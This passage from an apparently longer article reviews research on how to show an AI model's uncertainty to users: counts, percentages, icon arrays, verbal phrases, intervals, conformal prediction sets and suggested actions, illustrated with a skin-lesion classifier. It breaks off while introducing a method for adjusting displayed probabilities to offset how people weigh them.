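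Counts also affected how sure people felt. When the network agreed with a participant who was wrong, the participant's confidence rose by an average of 13 points among those who saw only the label and 10 among those who saw the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 among those who saw counts. A good display should lower confidence in wrong answers, but about two-thirds of these cases came from a single harmless mole, the one at 64, which the network and 44 of the 50 participants mistook for cancer. Participants who saw counts did not report understanding the network's confidence any better than those who saw percentages.

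The main result rests on few people, only about a dozen for each display. The 103 answers in the counts group came from perhaps 13 participants, who gave roughly eight each. The regression that Cao and colleagues describe for each display has the network's confidence as its only input, so it appears to treat answers from one person as if they came from different people. If four of the 13 followed the confidence closely and the others ignored it, counting answers instead of people would make the result look more certain than it is. A later regression, which pools all four displays, does allow for differences between participants.

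The link had a chi-squared statistic of 26, when about 4 is enough for significance, so it may well remain significant after a correction. Odd features of particular lesions can't easily explain it, because the other three groups saw the same lesions and showed no such pattern. But the study needs repeating with more people and more lesions. The repeat should also test directly whether the link is stronger with counts than with percentages, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't establish that difference.

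### A sentence with the wrong counts

Another problem with the counts display is that its numbers do not follow from calibration. For the lesion with a recalibrated confidence of 72, participants read, "In 100 samples like this, AI would predict 72 to be benign". They also read that 51 of those 72 would be benign in reality.

An appendix to the paper derives these figures. It takes n lesions that all get the same score q for "benign", and calculates

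labelled benign = n × q = 100 × 0.72 = 72

labelled benign and really benign = n × q × q = 100 × 0.72 × 0.72 = 51.8

The first line is the mistake. Lesions with the same score fall on the same side of the threshold, so the classifier labels all 100 benign. Calibration then says how many of those labels are right:

labelled benign = 100

labelled benign and really benign = 100 × 0.72 = 72

The appendix in effect describes a classifier that picks its labels at random, choosing "benign" for 72% of the lesions. Out of 100 lesions, such a classifier would label 28 as cancer and be right about only 8 of those. Overall it would get about 60 right, although the network's calibrated confidence implies 72.

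The appendix defines similar lesions as those with the same score. One could defend the sentence by taking "samples like this" to mean lesions that look alike to a person, since the network could give those different scores and labels. But then neither 72 nor 51 would follow from the score.

A participant who divided 51 by 72 would get 71%, close to the correct 72% chance that the lesion is benign (the difference comes from rounding 51.8 down). If she noticed only the 72, she would be right by accident. But the sentence begins with "100 samples" and ends with 51 benign ones, so she could easily conclude that a lesion like hers has about an even chance of being cancer, when the calibrated figure is 28%. She might also think that the network would call 28 similar lesions cancer, and conclude that its answer was partly luck.

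A correct sentence would be "Of 100 lesions with this score, the AI labels all 100 benign; 72 are benign and 28 are melanomas." The reader doesn't have to divide anything, and the sentence includes the number of melanomas, which the original sentence leaves out.

At a confidence of 72, the mistake might not change what she does, because a 28% chance of cancer is already well above the 10% threshold for seeing a doctor in the earlier example. It could change her decision at 95, where the display would show that the AI predicts 95 to be benign and that 90 of them are. Someone who took this as 90 in 100 would put the chance of cancer at 10%, twice the correct 5%, and might see a doctor unnecessarily.

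The error also suggests another explanation for the main result. As confidence rises from 60 to 90, the percentage on the screen rises by 30 points, but the last number in the sentence rises by 45, from 36 to 81. Participants who saw counts may have followed the network's confidence more closely because the display exaggerated differences in confidence. Or they may have paid more attention because the sentence was longer and included an explicit statement that the AI would make mistakes. Cao and colleagues did not test a plain "72 in 100", so their experiment can't show that the counts themselves made the difference.

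### "Correct 5 out of 10 times"

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested a simpler wording, though for a model's overall accuracy instead of its confidence in one prediction. They asked crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, with 80 people in each set-up judging 20 reviews each. People working without the model were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Those who saw the model's label for each review were right 62% of the time, and those who were also told of its 87% accuracy were right 75% of the time.

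Lai and Tan then lied about the accuracy. They told some groups that the same model was right about 70%, 60% or 50% of the time. Trust, measured as the share of reviews on which people went along with the model, fell only a little as the stated accuracy fell. People who read "50%" still followed the model more than people who read nothing about its accuracy. A model that is right half the time on a question with two answers is as useful as a coin, so these participants had apparently treated the mere presence of a number as a recommendation. (Following such a model would have cost them nothing, since they were no better than a coin themselves, but few can have known that.)

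For other groups, the researchers added "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times" to the stated accuracy. Trust was about 10 points lower than with "50%" alone, and roughly the same as with no stated accuracy. The count seems to have made people notice how poor 50% accuracy is.

Their accuracy fell too, by about 7 points, which sounds like a reason not to use counts. It follows almost entirely from the lie. If people go along with the model on a share t of the reviews, and do so equally often whether it is right or wrong, then

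accuracy = t × 0.87 + (1 − t) × 0.13

because departing from the model gives the right answer only in the 13% of cases where the model is wrong. Each point of trust lost costs 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 points of accuracy, so a drop of 10 points in trust should lower accuracy by 7.4. The participants responded sensibly to a false statement, and paid for it because the model was much better than they had been told.

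The experiment is larger than Cao and colleagues' and its wording is correct. But the people who saw "5 out of 10" also saw "50%", followed by an explanation of what it meant. Repeating the figure in another form, without a count, might have had the same effect. Lai and Tan also added counts only to the false figures of 50% and 60%, so the study can't show whether "about 9 out of 10" would have helped people use the model at its true accuracy.

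### Better trust without better decisions

To learn whether counts improve decisions, researchers need to attach them to individual predictions from a model whose probabilities match outcomes. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, did this with 72 crowdworkers, who predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Half of them read that the model's prediction was "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". This wording fits the definition of calibration, and the researchers had checked that the model was calibrated.

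As intended, the count made people's trust depend more on the model's confidence. Without it, people switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. The count made them switch much more often when confidence was above 80% and, if anything, slightly less often when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared when participants had to decide whether to hand the question to the model without seeing its answer.

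But the final answers were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen the records to include many hard ones, and on these records participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model was right 75% of the time. The records where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, so a participant who rejected a 55% prediction had no better answer to replace it with. Where the model had high confidence, people usually agreed with it already. A well-understood confidence score improves decisions only when the reader has information that the model lacks, or can at least do better in the cases where the model's confidence is low.

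The experiment assigned nine people to each of eight combinations of conditions, though the main comparison pools 36 people who saw the count and 36 who did not. No group saw a percentage, so the experiment is evidence that people can use a count, but not that they use it better than "80%". Counting out of ten also loses detail. The researchers rounded to the nearest whole number, so a prediction with 96% confidence would have appeared as "10 times out of 10", which implies that the model is never wrong about people like this.

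No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared counts with percentages for an AI's predictions. Newer studies test whether people respond to a displayed confidence at all, with mixed results. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people rated one of two models as more trustworthy, in line with the percentages they saw. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people an AI's confidence led them to follow its correct suggestions more and its incorrect ones less. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to an AI's answer. Percentages therefore don't always fail as they did in the skin-lesion study, and a new comparison should not assume that the percentage group will ignore the number.

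A display that works can also do harm. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, found that low confidence made clinicians trust the AI less and take longer over a diagnosis. High confidence made their diagnoses slightly worse, probably because they checked less. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether a chatbot's answer was right, a wrong answer marked high confidence damaged trust more than a right answer marked low confidence. A count that mentions the expected failures, such as "wrong about 1 time in 10", might reduce that loss of trust, but nobody appears to have tried it.

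### Why counts can alarm people

Good evidence from outside AI shows that people can judge the same risk differently when it is given as a count rather than a percentage. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real patients in psychiatric hospitals and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving. In one survey, 409 members of a professional association replied, 28% of those who received the questionnaire. Clinicians considered a patient much more dangerous when they read his risk as a count than when they read it as a comparable probability. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the frightening images that counts evoke. Readers can more easily picture twenty violent people when they read "20 out of 100 patients" than when they read "20% likely".

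The count in that example also names a group, which the percentage doesn't, so the image may come as much from the word "patients" as from the count. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues surveyed 226 clinical psychologists for *Communicating violence risk* (2002) and found that counts led to more cautious decisions only among those who worked in forensic facilities. A vivid description of the violence had the same effect on those psychologists, which supports the explanation that counts work by evoking images.

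The difference reverses when people give the number themselves. Clinicians who answered on a scale of counts gave lower estimates than those who answered on a scale of probabilities. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found the same in Scotland. When asked how many times out of a given number a "likely" avalanche would happen, 54% of users gave an answer of 50% or less. Only 16–18% did so when they answered with a percentage or a rating of certainty. Answers given as counts also varied more.

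The two effects may have the same cause. If a count feels more alarming than the equivalent percentage, a person needs a smaller count to express the same degree of alarm. Either way, an experimenter who records some people's beliefs as counts and others' as percentages will find a difference caused by the response format rather than by the display.

More people would probably see a doctor about the mole if told "28 of 100 lesions with this score are melanomas" than if told "28% chance of melanoma". That would be good at 28%, but at 2% the same wording could frighten people who have no reason to see one. Neither group has necessarily misread the number, since a person can understand that 2 in 100 means 2% and still give the two melanomas too much weight. Counting the 98 harmless moles instead would describe the same risk but draw less attention to the melanomas.

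### Neglecting the denominator

Counts also lead to denominator neglect, in which people focus on how many cases were affected and pay too little attention to the total. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a disease that kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14 of every 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. Percentages avoid this problem because they always have the same denominator.

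In the related "1 in X" effect, people tend to judge a risk of 1 in 200 to be larger than a risk of 5 in 1,000, though they are equal. Risks in the "1 in X" form are also awkward to compare, because a larger X means a smaller risk. Counts don't always make a forecast easier to understand. Joslyn and Nichols (2009) found that people understood uncertain weather forecasts better with percentages than with counts.

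Displays can guard against denominator neglect by using the same denominator throughout, usually 100. But this hides the sample size, which counts were also meant to reveal. A display of real counts might show "18 of 25" beside one mole and "4 of 5" beside the next. A reader who neglects denominators would think the first mole much more likely to be benign, although its figure is 72% and the second mole's is 80%. In the film example, the same error would happen to help, because "80 of 100" looks more impressive than "9 of 10" and does rest on better evidence.

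A display can avoid the conflict by giving the frequency and the sample size separately, as in "72 of every 100 lesions with this score are benign (estimated from 25 lesions)". The fixed denominator makes predictions easy to compare, and the note in brackets helps the reader judge how far to trust the 72. But readers then have to understand two numbers, and some will skip the second because people readily ignore sample size.

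### Icon arrays

An icon array shows the whole denominator at once, typically as a grid of ten rows of ten symbols. For example, 72 symbols might be in one colour for benign lesions and 28 in another for melanomas. The reader can compare the coloured areas without arithmetic and sees both outcomes, so the designer doesn't have to choose which one to mention.

Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison's *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) reviews research in which icon arrays made estimates of risk more accurate, reduced denominator neglect and helped people grasp how serious a medical risk was. Displays based on frequencies seem to help most when readers are poor with numbers. In Chapman and Liu's study, by contrast, natural frequencies in text helped mainly those who were already good with numbers, so a picture may help people whom the counts alone do not. Gigerenzer likewise recommends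 tree diagrams of counts for some people and grids of icons for others.

None of the experiments on counts and AI predictions described above used an icon array, so its value for a classifier's output is inferred from studies of medical risks. A grid of 100 can't show a risk of 0.3%, and switching to a grid of 1,000 for rare outcomes makes displays harder to compare. A hundred neat symbols also look like a hundred real patients, which is misleading if the engineers had data on only five. Without a caption, the reader can't tell whether the symbols stand for lesions like hers, the network's past predictions, or parts of her own mole.

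Even people who see the proportion correctly may disagree about whether it is a good chance or a poor one. Rakotondravony and colleagues showed icon arrays to 250 people, 50 speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. The coloured tiles in each array, which participants could count, stood for the chance of winning a prize. Participants picked the phrase that best described that chance from a list of 18 that included "probable" and "little chance". For an array showing 40%, the Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 phrases and the Mandarin speakers used 7. People agreed more about arrays above 80%.

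## Words, ranges and sets of labels in place of a percentage

Even people who see a proportion clearly in an icon array disagree about whether to call it "probable". Some displays settle that for the reader by replacing the percentage with a word, a list of possible labels or a suggested action. Others keep the percentage and add a range. For the lesion with a score of 0.72 for "benign", the options might look like this:

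| Display | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Probably benign" | The exact probability |
| Range | "72% benign (52–86%)" | Which values in the range are more likely |
| Set of labels | "Mole or melanoma" | How likely each label is |
| Suggested action | "See a doctor" | The probability, and the threshold for acting on it |

(The range assumes that 18 of 25 test lesions with similar scores were benign. It covers the long-run shares that would fit such a small sample reasonably well.)

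### What "possible" and "likely" mean to people

Words such as "likely" and "unlikely" convey a rough order, since almost everyone ranks the first above the second, but they don't convey a specific probability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, cites studies in which people used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

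People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. When two events are equally common, they take it to mean a higher probability for the more serious one. If the phrase stands for a calibrated probability, that probability already reflects the base rate, so someone who reads the phrase as a lower probability because a disease is rare counts the base rate twice.

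*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) measured how vague such phrases are to a single reader. A language model wrote answers with varying degrees of confidence in seven languages. Ten people per language then gave the lowest and highest probability that each of 80 phrasings could mean. The average gap between the two was 22 percentage points in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi.

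Readers also disagreed with each other, and the study probably understates how much, because the researchers excluded anyone who gave a very confident phrase a minimum below 40% or a very doubtful one a maximum above 60%. Japanese readers gave the most confident phrases lower probabilities than readers of the other languages did. But the model wrote separate phrases for each language, so the Japanese phrases may have been weaker.

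One remedy is to print the numerical range beside the word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested sentences from IPCC reports on people in 24 countries. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the sentences also gave the range, readers' answers were closer to the official definitions and they distinguished the terms better. Some may have copied the range, but that is still better than guessing what the word means.

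### The advice that words imply

"There is some chance that I'll come" and "it is doubtful that I'll come" can describe the same low probability, but the first draws attention to the possibility that the speaker will come and the second to the possibility that they won't. Psychologists call this property directionality. Percentages usually draw attention to the event happening, even when they are low.

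*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) asked 258 Canadians and Americans to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. Depending on the version, the adviser said that a large rise was "unlikely", had "about a 20% chance", was "likely" or had "about a 70% chance". Participants learned what happened to the stock and then rated the adviser's credibility.

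When an adviser gave a stock a low chance of rising and it fell, the adviser got more credit for having said "unlikely" than for having said 20%. When the stock rose, the adviser who had said "unlikely" was judged more harshly. The format made no difference to how advisers were judged on high forecasts, where the word and the number both suggest a rise. Collins and Mandel conclude that people hear "unlikely" as advice not to buy and judge the adviser by how that advice turns out. In a second experiment, words conveyed the implied recommendation more clearly than the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than the recommendation. Collins and Mandel suggest that experts give forecasts as numbers and make any recommendation separately, with reasons.

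Their advice matters for the skin classifier. "Cancer is unlikely" and "there is a 20% chance of cancer" can describe the same probability, but the first sounds as if the patient needn't see a doctor, even though 20% is above the 10% threshold for seeing one. However, the experiment measured credibility in an imagined scenario, so it doesn't show how many patients would stay at home because they read "unlikely".

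### Language models that state how sure they are

A chatbot usually communicates its uncertainty in words, if at all. But the underlying language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D for a multiple-choice question. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared this internal confidence with the confidence users infer from the text alone in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024).

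In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing):

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
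| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The internal numbers contained information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached the users. On the multiple-choice questions, users also overestimated how often the models were right.

In the second experiment, with 179 other people, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed these phrases closely. People were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

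Steyvers and colleagues had assigned the phrases without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of phrases that reflected that confidence, they reanalyzed only the cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The participants' own answers were no more accurate, though, because most of them knew too little about the subject to improve on an answer they had reason to doubt. The result is also a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose phrases were reliable throughout. People who had learned to trust the phrases might respond more strongly.

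The models in that study are old, and later researchers have tried to make models choose suitable phrases themselves. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that estimates a model's confidence in a statement by checking it against the model's other answers to the same question, then adds a phrase that matches that confidence. The researchers matched phrases to probabilities using a meta-analysis of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". The meta-analysis gives the average reading of each expression, so the chosen phrase will suit the average reader but still mislead many others.

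Asking the model for a percentage does not avoid the problem. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. A chatbot generates the percentage in its answer as text, and that percentage need not match the model's internal probability.

Terranova and colleagues compared these signals in 23 versions of openly available models. On multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the share of repeated answers that agreed, then words (converted to probabilities using people's readings of them), and last the percentages the models gave. Some of those percentages were below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right.

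When the models had to write their own answers, words were better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities for the text, but both were badly calibrated. The calibration error for words was 0.49, so the confidence that readers would infer was off by 49 percentage points on average. The models were small or medium-sized, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for the leading chatbots of 2026.

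The wording of an expression of uncertainty matters, as well as the level of confidence it conveys. In a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, and an impersonal statement of uncertainty had a smaller effect. In the chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues, the small effects of confidence marks disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

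A single score or phrase for a whole answer also doesn't show which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with a language model's answers. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw each uncertain word highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no information about uncertainty.

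Highlighted words made people agree with the model more often, although a warning should make them agree less. Scores for each step did not increase agreement, but people who saw them checked other sources less. No display reliably improved accuracy.

Readers can also mistake the word-level highlighting for a measure of whether a statement is true, when it reflects how likely the model was to choose each word. If the model's probability is split between "doctor" and "physician", each word gets a modest probability, though the uncertainty may be only about wording. Every word of a made-up dose can have a high probability. The three displays also calculated uncertainty in different ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of finer detail.

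### Ranges and dots

Ranges are most common when a model predicts a quantity, such as a temperature or the number of nurses a ward will need. A 95% prediction interval should contain the actual value 95% of the time. Unlike a single best guess, the interval shows how far off the prediction might be.

People can mistake the ends of the range for separate forecasts. *Decisions With Uncertainty* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2013) describes this error with temperatures. When a forecast shows tomorrow's high with a bracket around it for the uncertainty, some readers take the top of the bracket as the day's high and the bottom as the night's low. Joslyn calls this the deterministic construal error. It resembles the belief that a 30% chance of rain means rain for 30% of the day. In both cases, the reader turns a statement about uncertainty into a definite forecast of something else.

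Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, found a different misreading among professionals. Sixteen staff at a German hospital, 12 of whom drew up shift plans, used a prototype that forecast how many nurses a ward would need each day. A dark line showed the forecast and a lighter band the 95% interval. Participants had to pick out certain days from the chart. Their answers scored from 0 to 1, with points lost both for missing a day and for naming a wrong one:

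| Days to find | Average score |
|---|---|
| Days when the plan needed changing | 0.94 |
| Days with the lowest demand | 0.70 |
| Days with the least uncertain demand forecast | 0.38 |
| Days with the most uncertain absence forecast | 0.31 |

When people were asked which day's forecast was most uncertain, they often chose the day when the band was highest instead of the day when it was widest. They still made this error when a note on the screen explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. A planner who makes the same error will add reserve staff on busy days rather than unpredictable ones.

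The band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Less confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but these people had often misread how uncertain it was. Some also didn't know how to use the information. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning extra staff for days when absences were hard to predict. The study shows that experienced staff can misread a band, but a sample of 16 people from one hospital can't establish how many do. Rollwagen and colleagues note that people in earlier studies understood intervals without any explanation.

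A quantile dotplot shows the whole range of outcomes as dots that readers can count. To make one for a bus, a designer divides the predicted arrival times into, say, 20 slices of equal probability and draws one dot for each slice at its place on the time axis. The dots pile up where arrival is most likely, and each stands for a 5% chance. If three dots lie to the left of minute 8, someone who reaches the stop then has a 15% chance of having missed the bus.

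Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, paid people according to how well they chose when to leave for a bus. Those who saw plots with 50 dots earned, on average, 97% of what perfect decisions would have earned, 5 percentage points more than those who saw no information about uncertainty. People who saw text, such as the chance of arrival by a certain time, did less well, and their results depended on which probability the designers chose to state.

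Dotplots lose fine detail, since 20 dots can't show a 1% risk. A reader could mistake the dots for 20 buses that somebody observed. Dotplots also need a scale to spread the dots along, and a classifier's prediction of "benign" or "cancer" has none. A plot of it would be an ordinary icon array in two colours.

### Sets of labels

A classifier can list several labels instead of giving one label and a percentage. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a guidebook for designers, gives the example "This photo might be of New York, Tokyo, or Los Angeles". It recommends such lists especially when confidence is low, because several options prompt people to use their own judgement. The designer of an ordinary list chooses its length, whereas conformal prediction lets the length vary and guarantees how often the list will contain the right label.

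Suppose engineers have a classifier for moles, melanomas and warts, and want its sets to contain the correct label 80% of the time.

1. They take labelled lesions that the classifier did not train on. Nine will do for an example.
2. For each lesion they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. In order, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
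3. They multiply the number of lesions plus one by the target, and round up if necessary: (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score, 0.70, becomes the cut-off.
4. For a new lesion, the set includes every label whose error score would be at most 0.70. In other words, it includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

| New lesion | Mole | Melanoma | Wart | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Mole |
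| B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Mole, melanoma |
| C | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Mole |

If the new lesion comes from the same population as the nine, its error score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. In eight of those ten positions, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the correct label. The method works even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor classifier will produce larger sets. It fails if the new lesions differ from the old ones.

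The 80% is an average over cases, not the probability that the set for the lesion on the screen is right. Among 1,000 lesions, 900 might be harmless and 100 melanomas. Sets that contained the right label for 780 of the harmless lesions and 20 of the melanomas would meet the target exactly but miss 80 of the melanomas. Engineers can guarantee 80% for each class by calculating a separate cut-off for each, if they have enough labelled melanomas. Even then, the 80% is an average over melanomas, so a patient would be wrong to read it as the chance that her own set is right.

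A set also omits the probabilities. Lesions A and C both appear as "mole", so a reader might conclude that the classifier has ruled out melanoma for both. But the classifier gives lesion C a 25% probability of melanoma. Assuming the probabilities are calibrated, that is well above the 10% at which the patient should see a doctor. The cut-off of 0.30 comes from the coverage target and doesn't account for the harm of missing a cancer.

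### Whether sets improve decisions

In a preregistered trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*) found that people classified items more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. Unlike a fixed size, the size of a conformal set indicates how hard the case is. The comparison does not show that sets are better than a label with a percentage.

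In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), people who saw conformal sets for easy images did no better, and sometimes worse, than people who saw the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers. Sets helped most with images unlike those the model had trained on, especially when the sets were small. The coverage guarantee does not hold for such images, so the benefit must have come from the shortlist itself.

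In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) required people to choose a label from the set, which avoids the question of how they interpret it. In a study with 2,751 participants, people did better under this rule than when they could choose any label, apparently because they too often went outside sets that contained the right one. The drawback is that a person who would have recognised a melanoma unaided can't answer "melanoma" if the set omits it. In a later paper, Straitouri and colleagues found that designing a system to limit this harm may mean lower average accuracy.

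In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2025), Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues found that prediction sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others in their experiments. Guaranteeing the same coverage for every group increased the disparity, probably because the harder groups then got longer and less useful sets. Making the sets similar in size across groups reduced the disparity.

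Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it is unclear how a coverage guarantee should inform a decision. Someone with calibrated probabilities can weigh each outcome by how likely and how harmful it is, but a set doesn't give the probability of each label in it. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) reply in effect that sets suit a cautious decision-maker, who wants the action with the best worst case among the labels in the set. That is a sensible way to use a set, but only if its coverage is high enough for the stakes, and the patient with lesion C had no part in choosing the coverage level.

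### Describing where a model is weak

A percentage can leave out information about the model that patients need, such as which characteristics it ignores. Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, looked at feedback on an online tool that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a baby. The tool already gave both a percentage, such as 35.04%, and a count "out of 100 couples", but 24% of the 37 patients who left feedback did not understand their results. The most common question was whether the prediction still applied to someone with a characteristic that the tool hadn't asked about. Presenting the 35% in another format would not answer that question, but a sentence explaining that the model ignores smoking and body mass index would.

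Google PAIR makes the same point with a running app. It recommends "It's after 6pm and our run route recommendations don't include street light data" over "Be careful on your evening run". From the first message, the runner learns that she needs to consider street lighting herself. This helps reduce the double counting that occurs when people don't know what information a model has already used.

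Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested a more automatic version. They trained a decision tree to find the kinds of people for whom an income classifier tended to be wrong. Then 272 Americans judged from census records whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, with feedback after every answer. The classifier was right on 80% of the records:

| Display | Correct |
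|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Label only | 79.0% |
| Label and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Label and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Label, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Both numbers made people more likely to reject wrong advice when the number was low and to accept it when the number was misleadingly high. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing accuracy for similar people helped users slightly more in deciding when to trust the model, but the differences they cite are too small to support this.

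Participants saw a line such as "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%", with no indication of who counted as similar. The decision tree could have supplied that, but the researchers feared that its branches would overwhelm people. The experiment therefore compared one percentage with another and did not really test a description of the model's weaknesses. The second percentage came from a tree that was right only 66% of the time about where the classifier would fail.

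### Categories, suggested actions and the hidden threshold

In their design guides, large companies often recommend leaving the percentage out. Google PAIR asks what a user should do differently at 87% than at 85.8%, and offers "High", "Medium" and "Low" as an alternative, with a clear action for each. Apple advises developers to turn confidence into ideas that people already understand. A music app should show "Because you listen to pop music" rather than "97% match", and an app that predicts fares should show "This is a good time to buy" or "Consider waiting for a better price". Apple makes an exception for weather, sport and polls, where people expect numbers. It also tells developers to check that confidence matches the quality of the results before showing it in any form, and generally to hide results when confidence is low.

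Rollwagen and colleagues reach similar conclusions from the nurses' difficulties. They recommend coloured risk categories, a written warning when a forecast is very uncertain, and suggestions such as scheduling reserve staff. They have not tested whether the new displays would work better.

Showing a suggested action instead of a percentage means people can't misread the percentage, but it also makes a decision for them. Google PAIR points out that the design team sets the cut-offs between categories, and the user usually can't see them. If "high" begins at 80%, then 79% and 81% get different labels, while 81% and 99% get the same one.

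When a label recommends an action, the cut-off includes a judgement about what matters to the user. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a fare will fall by $50 and a 30% chance that it will rise by $100. Waiting saves 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = $5 on average, so the app recommends it. A traveller who could not afford another $100 should buy now, but she could not learn that from the words "Consider waiting". A company could also set the cut-off to benefit itself, for instance by advising people to buy early because it earns money on each sale.

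Percentages have the opposite drawback. The design studio Projects by IF warns that displays of confidence can create false certainty and shift responsibility from the provider to the user, who is blamed for misreading a number she was never trained to read. Who chose the threshold matters much more when a model assesses a mole than when it recommends music, so a medical display could give both the advice and the reason for it: "See a doctor. The chance of melanoma is 28%, and we advise a visit above 10%." A patient who only wants to know what to do can stop after the first sentence, and one who weighs the risks differently has the numbers she needs to disagree.

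## Whether to change the number to fit how people weigh it

Words, ranges and sets of labels are meant to stop people misreading a number. They help less when someone reads the number correctly but gives it the wrong weight. For example, a patient may know that her chance of melanoma is 28% but act as if it were 10%. Some researchers therefore propose changing the displayed number so that it affects decisions as much as the original should have.

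### The probability weighting function

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992, describes how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The probability weighting function converts a stated probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

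The constant γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the amount of distortion. At γ = 1 there is none. Take a reported 90% and γ = 0.71. Then 0.9^0.71 is 0.928 and 0.1^0.71 is 0.195, which add up to 1.123. Raising 1.123 to the power 1/0.71 gives 1.177, so

w(0.9) = 0.928 / 1.177 = 0.79 and w(0.1) = 0.195 / 1.177 = 0.17.

People with this γ would treat a 90% chance like 79% and a 10% chance like 17%. These weights add up to 96%, which would make no sense if they were beliefs that it will rain and that it won't. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) describes decision weights as apparent probabilities that researchers infer from people's choices. Someone can know that 90% means nine times in ten and still choose as if it were 79%. They may have a good reason to, since neural networks' raw scores are often too high.

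The value of γ depends on whom researchers study. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, the best fit for Americans in an international survey. *Limited or Biased* (2022), which simulates investors, uses the same formula with an estimate of 0.61. At that value, people would weigh 90% as if it were 71%.

### Correcting forecasts of rain and loan repayment

Nizri and colleagues tried to cancel the distortion by running the function backwards. If people weigh 91% as 80%, a system can display 91% whenever the calibrated probability is 80%. The function has no simple exact inverse, so they used an approximation:

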